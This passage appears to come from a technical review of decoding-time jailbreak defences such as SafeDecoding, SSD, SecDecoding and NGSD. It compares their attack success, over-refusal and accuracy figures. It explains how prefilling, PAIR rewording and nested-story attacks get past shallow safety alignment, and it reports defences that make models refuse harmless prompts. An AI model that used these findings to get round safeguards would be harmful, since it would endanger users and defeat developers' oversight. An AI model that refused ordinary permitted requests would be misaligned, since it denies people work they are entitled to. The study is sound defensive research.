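Stopping the expert's guidance early therefore protects the quality of answers better than it prevents needless refusals. In a long calculation, the expert doesn't guide any digits after the second token, but it can still affect whether the model starts the calculation and how it lays it out. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, SafeDecoding raised Llama 2's false refusal rate on *XSTest* from 20.0% to 28.4% and lowered Vicuna's GSM8K score from 24.6 to 15.5.

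### What the original experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding in 2024 on models with about 7 billion parameters. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of PAIR attacks, in which another language model rewords harmful requests, from 88% to 4%. It cut the success rate of DeepInception attacks, which place the requests inside nested stories, from 100% to 0%. Six other defences left that rate at 88% or higher. The MT-Bench score fell by about 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama 2.

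The guided system was also safer than the expert alone, which had an attack success rate of 18% on PAIR. The high weight probably explains this, since it exaggerates what the expert learned from its small training set.

One expert could guide several models. Xu and colleagues trained a "universal" expert from Vicuna on refusals collected from different models, and used it to guide Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. The success rates of four attacks were within four percentage points of those with each model's own expert. All three models descend from the Llama family, so this is little evidence that an expert can guide an unrelated model.

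The results varied more between base models. These are the DeepInception figures, with harmful scores out of 5:

| Base model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, SafeDecoding | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 0% | 3.62 | 1.08 |
| Llama 2 | 10% | 0% | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Falcon | 96% | 0% | 3.30 | 1.18 |
| Guanaco | 100% | 2% | 4.34 | 2.54 |
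| Dolphin | 100% | 100% | 3.04 | 3.60 |

GPT-4 rated Guanaco's average reply as moderately harmful, even though the attack success rate was only 2%. The two results probably differ because the attack success rate uses a keyword rule that counts any reply containing a stock refusal phrase as safe. In one example, Guanaco apologised and declined to write the requested story, then offered an overview of its contents anyway.

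Xu and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They reported that 31 of 250 responses, about one in eight, first rejected a harmful query and then agreed to it, but they called such cases rare. The keyword rule especially favors a method that works by making refusal phrases more likely. That bias can't explain the Vicuna results, though, because the harmful scores also fell almost to the minimum, and Wang and colleagues later retested the method with a language model as judge and found attack success rates of 4% on PAIR and 0% on DeepInception.

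Dolphin is a version of Llama 2 that its developer fine-tuned to be "uncensored". SafeDecoding reduced its attack success rate on several other tests, but not on DeepInception. Dolphin may start complying again once guidance ends after the second token. Its expert may also be weaker, because Dolphin refused so seldom that Xu and colleagues had to change its system prompt to get any refusals to train the expert on. Testing Dolphin's expert alone would help distinguish these explanations.

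### Why the opening matters so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

One experiment compared a safety-trained chat model with the untuned model it came from, using 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer. The experiment fed the answers token by token to both models and measured the divergence between their next-token distributions at every position. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the untuned model did.

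They also tested how much a refusal opening reduces harmful replies by itself. The untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the reply already began with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The model had no safety training, but it had learned from ordinary writing that text that starts with a refusal normally continues as one.

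This explains why guiding two tokens can work well, since the base model will usually finish a refusal that the expert has started. It also suggests why two tokens are sometimes too few. A bare apology left about seven times as many harmful replies as the longer opening, which commits the model to refusing. Many chat models have had enough safety training to continue from the apology to a refusal, but a model like Dolphin may not have.

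A further experiment gives causal evidence. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they added a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, strongest on the first five tokens, the model kept most of its safety, and the rate rose to only 4.6%.

Shallow training is a natural result of how developers train models. The probability of a whole harmful reply h to a prompt x is a product:

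p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the reply's first token. If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero even if the second factor stays at 1. There is then little to gain from reducing the second factor.

The training data don't correct this either. Human writers rarely write examples that start to answer a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what it would write after one.

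Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the training signal. They assume that, after the first few tokens, the untuned model gives each later token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. They prove that the gradient of the next-token probabilities, which determines how much training can change them, is then smaller than C√(2ε). The constant C limits how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits. If ε is 0.02, for example, the limit is 0.2C. Training on the later tokens of a refusal therefore changes the model little, because it already predicts them well.

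Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in two Llama models. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening but settled closer to 0.5 than to 1. At 0.5 the limit is C, which rules out nothing. The measurements support the general idea that later tokens carry less new information, but they don't meet the theorem's conditions.

### When the reply has already begun

A prefilled reply already contains the first token of a harmful answer (h₁) and often many tokens after it, so making a harmful opening unlikely offers no protection. Qi and colleagues found that prefilling five tokens raised the Llama 2 chat model's attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%, and prefilling 40 raised it to 57.0%.

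SafeDecoding does almost nothing about this. Wang and colleagues tested it on the same 330 instructions, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 chat and Vicuna. These are the attack success rates:

| Base model | Defence | 10 prefilled tokens | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | None | 33.0% | 34.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 | SafeDecoding | 33.9% | 34.5% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna | None | 68.2% | 68.8% | 65.8% |
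| Vicuna | SafeDecoding | 64.5% | 68.8% | 65.2% |

On Llama 2, the largest difference that SafeDecoding made was four requests out of 330. (The undefended rates are lower than those of Qi and colleagues, who used a different judge and random sampling, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.)

Stopping guidance early is one problem, and the expert's training is another. Xu and colleagues trained the expert on refusals that start at the first word, so its training data had no replies that begin to comply and then stop. After a compliant opening, the expert may well predict more compliance, just as the base model does. If so, guidance has little difference between the two models to amplify, whatever the weight, and guiding 20 or 200 tokens with the same expert would probably help much less than the extra effort suggests.

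Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They collected 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In half of the training cases the refusal started immediately, and in the other half it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They added ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its usefulness.

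After this training, the Llama 2 chat model's attack success rate on prefilled replies was between 2.8% and 4.5%. Its win rate against an older model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Wang and colleagues trained their small expert in the same way, and its guidance reduced Llama 2's attack success rate to between 3.6% and 9.7%.

Training in stages can also make a model safer beyond the first few words of its reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that this approach suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, and made models more robust to prefilled replies.

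Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 prefilled tokens lowered refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but with 100 prefilled tokens it refused less than 25% of the time.

Recovery training also becomes less effective as the prefilled text gets longer. When Zhang and colleagues prefilled 500 tokens, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with this training refused between 47% and 61% of requests on four test sets. This was far better than the ordinary version, which refused at most 1.3%, but the trained model still gave many harmful replies.

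How much this matters in practice depends on who controls the start of the reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended that customers prefill replies to set their format. A changelog entry from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), notes that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilling. Other hosts can remove the option too. People who run an open-weight model themselves can prefill whatever they like, but they can also switch guidance off, so no guidance method protects against them.

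These tests are useful even where users can't prefill a reply, because a harmful opening can arise in other ways. An adversarial prompt may lead both the base model and the expert to favor a compliant first token, or random sampling may pick an unlikely compliant word. If the expert guides only the first two tokens, it can't correct the rest of the reply.

### Which threats need guidance for longer

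Early guidance works best against adversarial prompts when the model writes the reply from the first word and the base model still has some tendency to refuse. Most of the attacks in the SafeDecoding experiments were of this kind. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) later tested a different guidance method in *ALIGNBEAM* and also found that most of the safety gain came from the first three guided steps. However, one model needed 20 steps because with six it refused at first and then complied.

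Models that write out their reasoning before answering may need guidance beyond the first few words. Ghosal and colleagues studied reasoning models that accept both images and text. Their system scores each step of reasoning for safety and, if the score is too low, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" before the model tries again. Intervening within the first one to three steps was usually enough.

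On one model, this cut attack success from 63.3% to 5.7%, while accuracy on a set of visual mathematics problems, used to test usefulness, barely changed (65.2% before and 65.0% after). But a reasoning step can be a sentence or more, so these results don't show that two tokens would have been enough. The system also intervened only when it detected a problem, whereas SafeDecoding guides the opening of every reply.

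Safety training can also keep the advantage of acting early without depending on a few refusal words, such as an apology. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the request and then an explicit decision that determines what kind of response follows. Safety training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and hardly at all afterwards.

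Guidance has to stay available beyond the first few words when a reply is prefilled, when the base model tends to drop a refusal the expert started, or when the harm appears only later in the text. Lyu and colleagues found that a reply can turn harmful even after a long opening refusal.

Applying a fixed weight to every token would bring back the drawbacks that SafeDecoding avoids by guiding only the first few tokens. A system can avoid most of these drawbacks by checking the whole reply but changing it only when it finds a problem.

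Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this idea that needs no separate expert. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, their program copies the reply so far and inserts into the copy the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

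This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even with 500 prefilled tokens. It worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a DeepSeek reasoning model, because it relies on the model's tendency to refuse. If the system streams text to the user, a check every 100 tokens can let through almost 100 tokens of harmful text before it stops the reply.

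## Can disagreement between the models show when to intervene?

A system that changes a reply only when something is wrong needs a way to detect the problem. It can compare the two models' predictions. If the models answer harmless requests similarly but diverge on harmful ones, a gap between their predictions, known as a disagreement signal, indicates risk.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng built Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) on the premise that disagreement between the models can show when to intervene. They first measured how often their small expert, TinyLlama, chose the same tokens as the guided 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. On average, the two models agreed clearly more often on GSM8K math problems than on harmful requests, especially in the first few tokens, and the difference narrowed as the replies grew longer.

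### Disagreement without danger

Two groups of prompts can differ in average disagreement even if the levels for many individual replies overlap. Overlap is likely here because a small expert can disagree for reasons unrelated to harm. It may be worse at the task, like the expert that preferred 8 in the arithmetic prompt, or it may phrase things differently.

In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) measured this ordinary disagreement on 200 harmless prompts with nearly the same two models. TinyLlama, here without extra safety training, proposed tokens, and a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model accepted or rejected them. Average acceptance was 56.5% for chat, 53.8% for code, 53.2% for GSM8K and 51.8% for algebra. Abdellatif attributes the low figure for algebra to the small model's weaker arithmetic.

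The differences between tasks are small. A bigger problem for the premise is that the large model rejected more than two in five proposals even in harmless chat, so any sign of harm has to be distinguished from a lot of ordinary disagreement. Agreement is probably higher in SSD, because SSD compares the expert with a mixture that already includes the expert's predictions.

The premise can also fail in the other direction. If an adversarial prompt leads both models to comply, there is no disagreement to detect.

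### How SSD chooses between two settings

SSD adapts speculative decoding, a common way to make large models faster. A small draft model writes a few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. In the standard version, the program accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x)), where q is the large model's probability and p is the draft model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the large model than under the draft model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* that the output then has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own.

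In SSD, the safety expert writes the draft, and the program checks it against a mixture of the two models instead of the base model alone. The output therefore differs from the base model's by design, and *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) accordingly treats SSD as a safety intervention, separate from standard speculative decoding. The program repeats these steps:

1. The expert drafts three tokens.
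2. The base model computes its own probabilities at those positions in one pass.
3. At each position, the program mixes the two models' probabilities with the linear rule and picks a token. If this differs from the drafted token, the program keeps its own choice, discards the rest of the draft and goes back to step 1.
4. After every seven output tokens (a bin), the program computes the match ratio, which is the share of those tokens that the expert drafted and the mixture accepted.
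5. It compares this ratio with a threshold, initially 0.6, to choose the settings for the next bin.

A high match ratio selects the intersection scheme (with its fallback to the base model's own list) and an α of 0.3 for Llama 2. A low match ratio selects the union scheme and an α of 0.8. (The published pseudocode has this comparison the wrong way round, but the accompanying explanation is clear.)

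The program starts every reply with the intersection scheme. If the mixture accepts six of the first seven tokens, the match ratio is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the program stays with that scheme. If the mixture accepts only two, the ratio is about 0.29, and the program switches to the union scheme.

This can solve the earlier two-prompt example, where no fixed α worked. At an α of 0.3, the correct digit beats the wrong one by 0.55 to 0.335. At 0.8, "Sorry" beats "Sure" by 0.448 to 0.20. But this works only if each prompt gets the right scheme. If ordinary disagreement triggers the union scheme during a calculation, the wrong digit beats the correct one by 0.56 to 0.30.

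The threshold also changes during the reply. Each time the scheme stays the same, the program lowers the threshold by 0.1, and when the scheme changes, it resets the threshold to 0.6. Vicuna's intersection weight, which starts at 0.45, also falls to 0.3 if the scheme does not change. Wang and colleagues relax these settings because the two models agree more as the text gets longer. In a reply that stays in the intersection scheme, the rule works out as follows:

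| Output tokens | Threshold | Accepted tokens that trigger the union scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0.6 | 4 or fewer |
| 8–14 | 0.5 | 3 or fewer |
| 15–21 | 0.4 | 2 or fewer |
| 22–28 | 0.3 | 2 or fewer |
| 29–35 | 0.2 | 1 or none |
| 36–42 | 0.1 | None |

After the first 42 tokens, the threshold is zero and the match ratio can't fall below it. SSD keeps measuring agreement throughout the reply, but if those tokens don't trigger the union scheme, nothing later will. The threshold's decline seems steep. Abdellatif found that agreement increased with length, but acceptance of the first token in each draft rose only from 52.0% in the first 32 output tokens to 54.8% in the next 32.

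Seven tokens are also a small sample. If tokens were independent and the models agreed on 80% of them in harmless replies, about 15% of opening bins would still trigger the union scheme. If the models agreed on 40% of tokens in harmful replies, about 10% of opening bins would fail to trigger it. Longer bins would reduce both errors but delay the response to a harmful reply. Shen and colleagues instead open their gate only when the disagreement persists.

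The match ratio gives all seven tokens equal weight, although the earliest tokens probably matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied faster versions of speculative decoding that accept some drafted tokens the standard rule would reject. With Llama 3 models, six such methods preserved an average of 92% of the large model's advantage over the draft model on GSM8K, but only 68% of its advantage in resisting adversarial requests. The researchers traced most of the safety loss to drafted tokens near the start of the reply.

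### What SSD gains and loses

SSD works well against attacks that prefill the start of the model's reply. With 20 tokens prefilled, SSD cut the attack success rate against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 32.4% to 5.5%, while SafeDecoding left it at 30.6%. SSD reduced the rate against Vicuna from 68.8% to 10.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama expert, the rate fell from 49.8% to 5.9%.

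The comparison by Wang and colleagues doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the match ratio, because only one of the two experts, SSD's, had learned to recover from harmful openings.

SSD's results on Vicuna were weaker when the attack was in the prompt. SSD reduced the success rate of PAIR attacks from 80% to 18% and that of DeepInception attacks from 58% to 8%, while SafeDecoding reduced them to 4% and zero. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. Timing may also contribute, because SSD always uses a low weight for the first seven tokens, while SafeDecoding applies its weight of 3 to the first two, where most refusals begin.

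The best evidence that SSD is selective comes from *XSTest*, which has 250 safe prompts. When a language model judged the responses, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused 20.0% of these prompts without a defence, 20.8% with SSD and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. SSD therefore added about two refusals and SafeDecoding about 21. A keyword count gave higher rates but the same order (26.8%, 30.4% and 65.6%).

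Ratings of ordinary answers also held up. On the Llama 2 models and Vicuna, scores for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity fell by less than 4%. On Llama 3.1, the helpfulness score fell by 7%, from 4.23 to 3.93 out of 5. The GSM8K scores show a larger cost:

| Base model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3 | 31.5 | 26.5 |
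| Vicuna 7B | 24.6 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8 | Not tested | 75.2 |

SSD averages slightly higher than SafeDecoding across the three models tested with both methods (20.9 against 20.5), but only because of the results on Vicuna. On Llama 2 13B, which has the largest size advantage over its expert, SSD lost 5.8 points and SafeDecoding lost 0.8, as expected if the expert's weaker mathematics causes the damage.

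The expert can do this damage in two ways. Even in the intersection scheme, a highly confident expert can override the base model's preferred token if that token leads the expert's by less than about 0.43. When SSD mistakenly switches to the union scheme, the expert gets 80% of the weight for at least seven tokens.

The published results don't include how often SSD switched schemes on GSM8K, so we can't tell which of these mattered more. Knowing this would help in choosing a remedy, because a lower intersection weight would reduce the damage during normal operation, while a more accurate risk signal would reduce false alarms.

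False alarms may be short. In the union scheme, the mixture consists mostly of the expert's predictions, so it will tend to accept the expert's drafts. This raises the match ratio, and the program returns to the intersection scheme. However, the ratio is a poor measure of risk while the union scheme is on, because it mostly measures how well the expert agrees with itself.

### Comparing two small models instead

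Another way to separate danger from lack of ability is to compare two equally weak models, because their shared mistakes cancel out, as they do with an anti-expert. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a small model with a copy of it trained for safety. DExperts used this kind of contrast only to choose which tokens to promote, but SecDecoding also uses it to set how strongly to intervene.

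The safety training used only 36 harmful queries, with refusals written by a larger model, and 18 harmless ones, with answers written by the small model. Using the small model's own answers helps keep the two models similar on harmless requests.

At position n in the reply, the program adds up the differences between the two small models' probabilities for a fixed list of "safety tokens", ignoring tokens that both models rate as very unlikely. This sum, d, determines the guidance weight:

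α = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(n − 1))

The program then uses this weight in the DExperts formula, with the original small model as the anti-expert. At the start of a reply, a d of 0.5 gives a weight of about 9.9, and a d of 0.01 gives about 0.95. For a given d, the weight halves roughly every 14 tokens.

This signal can detect changes that SSD would miss. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained three models for safety, refusal words became more probable even when the trained model still complied. SSD's match ratio depends on which token each model selects, so it would not reflect a rise in probability that doesn't change the selected token.

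It is also very sensitive, since a total difference of one percentage point at the start gives nearly the full weight of 1 that proxy tuning uses. The safety tokens include "Sorry" and "cannot", but also "can", "but", "with", "your" and the comma, so a difference in ordinary phrasing can raise the weight.

In the original experiments, SecDecoding cut the average success rate of seven kinds of attack on Qwen2 7B from 68% to 1%, while SafeDecoding cut it to 13%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without its usual safety restrictions, SecDecoding cut the rate from 90% to 12%, compared with 71% for SafeDecoding. SecDecoding did less well on a set of role-play prompts called DAN, where 28% to 44% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model.

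These figures probably overstate the protection. Wang, Liu and colleagues generated only 32 tokens per reply and used a keyword rule like the one in the SafeDecoding experiments. This rule can miss cases where the model first refuses and then complies.

The effect on usefulness depended on the model. Qwen2 7B kept nearly all of its performance on general knowledge and truthfulness questions. Llama 3 70B lost 1.5 points on general knowledge, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 66.2 to 54.4. Both tests are multiple-choice and score only the first token, so they don't measure errors that build up over a long answer. The experiments also didn't test for over-refusal.

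Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, supplied such a test when they compared SecDecoding and SafeDecoding on two newer models. Attack success is the average over seven kinds of attack:

| Base model | Defence | Attack success | Over-refusal (*XSTest*) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | None | 65% | 1% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | SafeDecoding | 32% | 20% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | SecDecoding | 22% | 42% | 95% |
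| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | None | 51% | 3% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | SafeDecoding | 9% | 16% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | SecDecoding | 53% | 3% | 94% |

On Qwen3, SecDecoding did little harm to arithmetic but made the system refuse 42% of harmless prompts. This may be because safety training makes the expert overly cautious, and subtracting the small base model can't cancel that caution because the base model lacks it. A tenfold weight then amplifies the caution.

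SecDecoding gave the DeepSeek model no protection and did not change over-refusal. This may be because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. By the time it complies or refuses, the guidance weight may be close to zero, since it is at most 0.0005 at the 200th token. SafeDecoding did much better on the same model, so early guidance can work there, at least with a different expert.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues used SecDecoding as a baseline for their own rival method, so more careful tuning might improve SecDecoding's results. However, the two models failed in opposite ways, so a lower weight might help Qwen3 but would not help the DeepSeek model.

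### Reserving joint decoding for uncertain prompts

Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, limit the problem of false alarms by measuring disagreement only on prompts that a classifier can't confidently label. The classifier, which they call the gateway, reads the base model's internal activations and estimates how likely the prompt is to be harmful or safe. They trained it on about 11,000 examples. There are three routes:

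- If the harmful probability exceeds the safe one by more than 0.7, the program returns a fixed refusal.
- If the safe probability exceeds the harmful one by more than 0.7, the safety expert writes the whole reply alone.
- Otherwise, the base model and the expert generate the start of the reply together.

Apparently safe prompts go to the expert because the gateway often labels prefilled replies as safe. The expert is a copy of the base model, trained to recover from harmful openings, so it is much closer to the base model in ability than TinyLlama is to Llama 2.

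Joint decoding lasts for two tokens. At each one, the program builds an intersection set of five tokens, as in SafeDecoding, and computes the cosine similarity between the two models' probabilities for them. The similarity is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. If it is below 0.2, the program takes the expert's most probable token. Otherwise, the program mixes the models' predictions, with 80% of the weight on the expert.

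In the two-prompt example, the similarity is about 0.17 on the harmful prompt, so the expert takes over and the reply begins with "Sorry". On the arithmetic prompt, the similarity is about 0.56, so the program mixes the models, but a weight of 0.8 on the expert makes the wrong digit the most probable. Mixing with the same weight on the harmful prompt would also have made "Sorry" the most probable word. With so much weight on the expert, it often makes little difference whether the program mixes the models or lets the expert take over.

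SafeThinker's overall results are strong. On Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the success rate of PAIR attacks from 70% to zero, while SafeDecoding reduced it to 14%. On Llama 3 8B, SafeThinker cut the success rate of attacks that prefilled 20 tokens of the reply from 78.8% to 5.5%. Protection was weaker on the larger Qwen2.5 14B, where prefilling attacks succeeded 11.5% to 13.6% of the time, compared with about 32% without a defence.

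Utility changed little. GSM8K accuracy on Llama 3 fell from 72.3% to 72.2%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.56 to 6.39, compared with 5.80 under SafeDecoding. Accuracy in writing database queries fell from 97.0% to 92.9%.

These utility results depend more on the expert's quality than on the disagreement rule. On Qwen2.5 7B, the gateway sent all 1,319 GSM8K problems and all 1,572 database questions to the expert alone, so the program never compared the two models on them. The routing can be sensitive to the gateway's threshold, since raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 moved every database question to joint decoding. Fang and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that look harmful, where false alarms are most likely.

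They tested how much the takeover rule contributes by setting its threshold to zero. Cosine similarity can't be negative here, so this switches the rule off and leaves only the mixture. With ten prefilled tokens, the attack success rate was 3.9% without the rule and 2.1% with the usual threshold of 0.2, a difference of six requests out of 330. The rates for PAIR and DeepInception didn't change.

Fang and colleagues conclude that some attacks rarely make the two models diverge strongly. If so, disagreement is a poor warning sign for those attacks. But the models may diverge strongly, and the takeover may change nothing because the 80% weight on the expert already produces a refusal. Repeating the test with a lower weight would help distinguish these explanations.

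## Can the model's own sense of risk set the strength of guidance?

Disagreement between the base model and the safety expert is one sign of risk, and the base model's own assessment of a request can be another. Safety training has usually taught the base model to distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, so using this assessment requires no new training data or second model. It also shouldn't flag a hard arithmetic problem as risky, because it assesses harm rather than comparing answers. But a model with weak safety training may misjudge the same requests for which it needs guidance.

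### How well models recognise risk

The simplest way to get a risk estimate from a model is to ask it for one. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked eight open-weight models whether prompts from five test sets were harmful. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of warnings that were correct. The models' average scores ranged from 82.9 to 86.7 out of 100. Size made little difference, as Qwen2.5 scored 83.2 with 7 billion parameters and 84.9 with 72 billion.

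A program can also get the model's estimate of risk without asking for it. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to typical refusal openings and typical compliant ones after each prompt. This takes about 14 milliseconds on the largest Qwen2.5 model. It was almost as accurate as asking on Llama 3.1 8B (82.6 against 82.9), but clearly worse on Qwen3 32B (78.6 against 85.9).

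Models predict their own refusals less accurately on borderline requests. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four large models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. On requests a model refused 20% to 40% of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 78%. Llama also predicted refusal for about 31% of the requests it nearly always answered. A program that set the guidance weight from predictions like these would guide many harmless replies too strongly.

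A model that recognises a harmful request doesn't always refuse it. On about 5% of harmful prompts in one test set, the models that Yang and colleagues studied labelled the prompt unsafe when asked but then gave a harmful answer. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gap in nine models that received harmful text as part of an ordinary task. Explicitly telling these nine models to run a safety check substantially reduced harmful responses.

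*HARC* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on the model's internal activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmfulness and refusal correspond to separate directions in these activations, and the two diverge most in the late layers. The paper hypothesizes that some attacks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. When the signal is present, the base model could still detect the harm, and the expert could provide the refusal.

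It is less clear how well this works on models with weak safety training. Shen and colleagues tested Self-Reminder, which adds instructions telling the model to answer responsibly. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it cut the success rate of PAIR attacks from 26% to 2%. On Vicuna, which is the same size but has weaker safety training, it cut the rate only from 76% to 36%. Self-Exam, in which the model judges its own answer, did better on Vicuna, with a rate of 14%. This suggests that Vicuna's problem is partly that it gives answers it can recognise as harmful. But when the reply began with 20 compliant tokens, 27% of attacks still got past Self-Exam.

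### How NGSD combines the two signals

Shen and colleagues' method, Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD), uses the base model's rating of the prompt to set the guidance weight, and the model's disagreement with a small expert to determine when to apply it.

Before the reply begins, the base model gives the prompt four whole-number scores from 0 to 10:

- **Severity (S):** how dangerous the subject is in itself.
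- **Actionability (A):** how much concrete, usable detail the request seeks.
- **Evasion (E):** how strongly the request tries to get around safety rules, for example through role-play.
- **Targeting (T):** how specifically it refers to real people, places or times.

The program takes the two highest of A, E and T, calls them P₁ and P₂, and computes the risk score:

r = max(S, S/2 + (P₁ + P₂)/4)

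If r is above 5, α is 0.9 for the whole reply. Otherwise it is 0.1. (These extremes reflect the earlier finding that no fixed weight in between gave both safety and utility.)

As an example with invented scores, the shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for might get 4 for severity, 4 for actionability, 0 for evasion and 2 for targeting. Then r is the larger of 4 and 3.5, which is 4, so the weight is 0.1. Another request on the same subject might get 8 for actionability and 9 for evasion. Then r is 2 + 17/4, or 6.25, and the weight is 0.9.

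Severity dominates the formula by design. A severity of 6 gives the high weight whatever the other scores are. With a severity of 0, the other scores can raise r only to 5, which still gives the low weight. The cutoff is also abrupt. If the other scores are low, raising severity from 5 to 6 multiplies the weight by nine, and ratings are probably least reliable for borderline requests.

The second part of the method is the gate. At each token, the program measures disagreement as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities:

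I = ½ Σ |p_base(t) − p_expert(t)|

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The program adds it to a running total, v, that leaks a little at every step:

v ← (1 − 1/τ) v + I

A larger τ makes past disagreement fade more slowly. When v reaches a threshold, the program mixes the models with the linear rule over a union candidate set, picks the top token and resets v. At all other steps, it uses the base model's top token. The "neuron" in the method's name refers to the running total v, which resembles a nerve cell that charges up and fires, and not to a neuron inside the base model.

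The two-prompt example from earlier shows what the gate can filter out. Disagreement is 0.8 on the harmful prompt and 0.5 on the arithmetic prompt. Suppose it stays at those levels, τ is 2, the threshold is 1 and v resets to zero:

| Token | v when I = 0.5 | v when I = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.20, gate opens |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 1.20, gate opens |

At a steady disagreement of 0.5, the total approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the expert has no influence. At 0.8, the gate opens on every second token, an intervention rate of 50%. In general, steady disagreement opens the gate only if it exceeds the threshold divided by τ.

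If ordinary disagreement does open the gate during a calculation, the low weight is a second safeguard. At an α of 0.1, the correct digit still has a probability of 0.65, against 0.245 for the wrong one. The expert can overturn the base model's choice only where that choice leads by less than about 0.11, compared with 0.43 in SSD's intersection scheme.

With these settings, the gate lets the base model choose the first token of a harmful reply, so the reply begins with "Sure" and the expert has to steer it towards a refusal afterwards. This happens in one of the published examples, where guided Vicuna says it would be happy to help, restates the harmful request and only then refuses. The method therefore benefits from an expert that has learned to recover from compliant openings, as NGSD's experts have.

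Guidance late in a reply can also make the model keep repeating the same refusal, as Shen and colleagues show with an SSD example. NGSD adds a rule that ends the reply within 128 tokens of a detected refusal.

When the rating and the gate conflict, the rating matters more. If the base model gives the harmful prompt a risk score of 5 or less, "Sure" outscores "Sorry" 0.725 to 0.091, however often the gate opens. The expert can't correct such a serious misjudgement because the low rating removes nearly all of the expert's influence.

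The gate also saves little computation. The program needs the expert's probabilities at every token to measure disagreement, even when they don't affect which token it picks. In a test on 50 prompts, NGSD generated 17.8 tokens per second and SSD 17.0.

### Results on three models

Shen and colleagues compared NGSD with SafeDecoding and SSD, using the same experts for NGSD and SSD. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates:

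| Base model | Defence | PAIR | 20 prefilled tokens | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | None | 76% | 67.3% | 21.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | SafeDecoding | 4% | 67.3% | 10.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | SSD | 28% | 32.1% | 13.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | NGSD | 6% | 3.9% | 17.8% |
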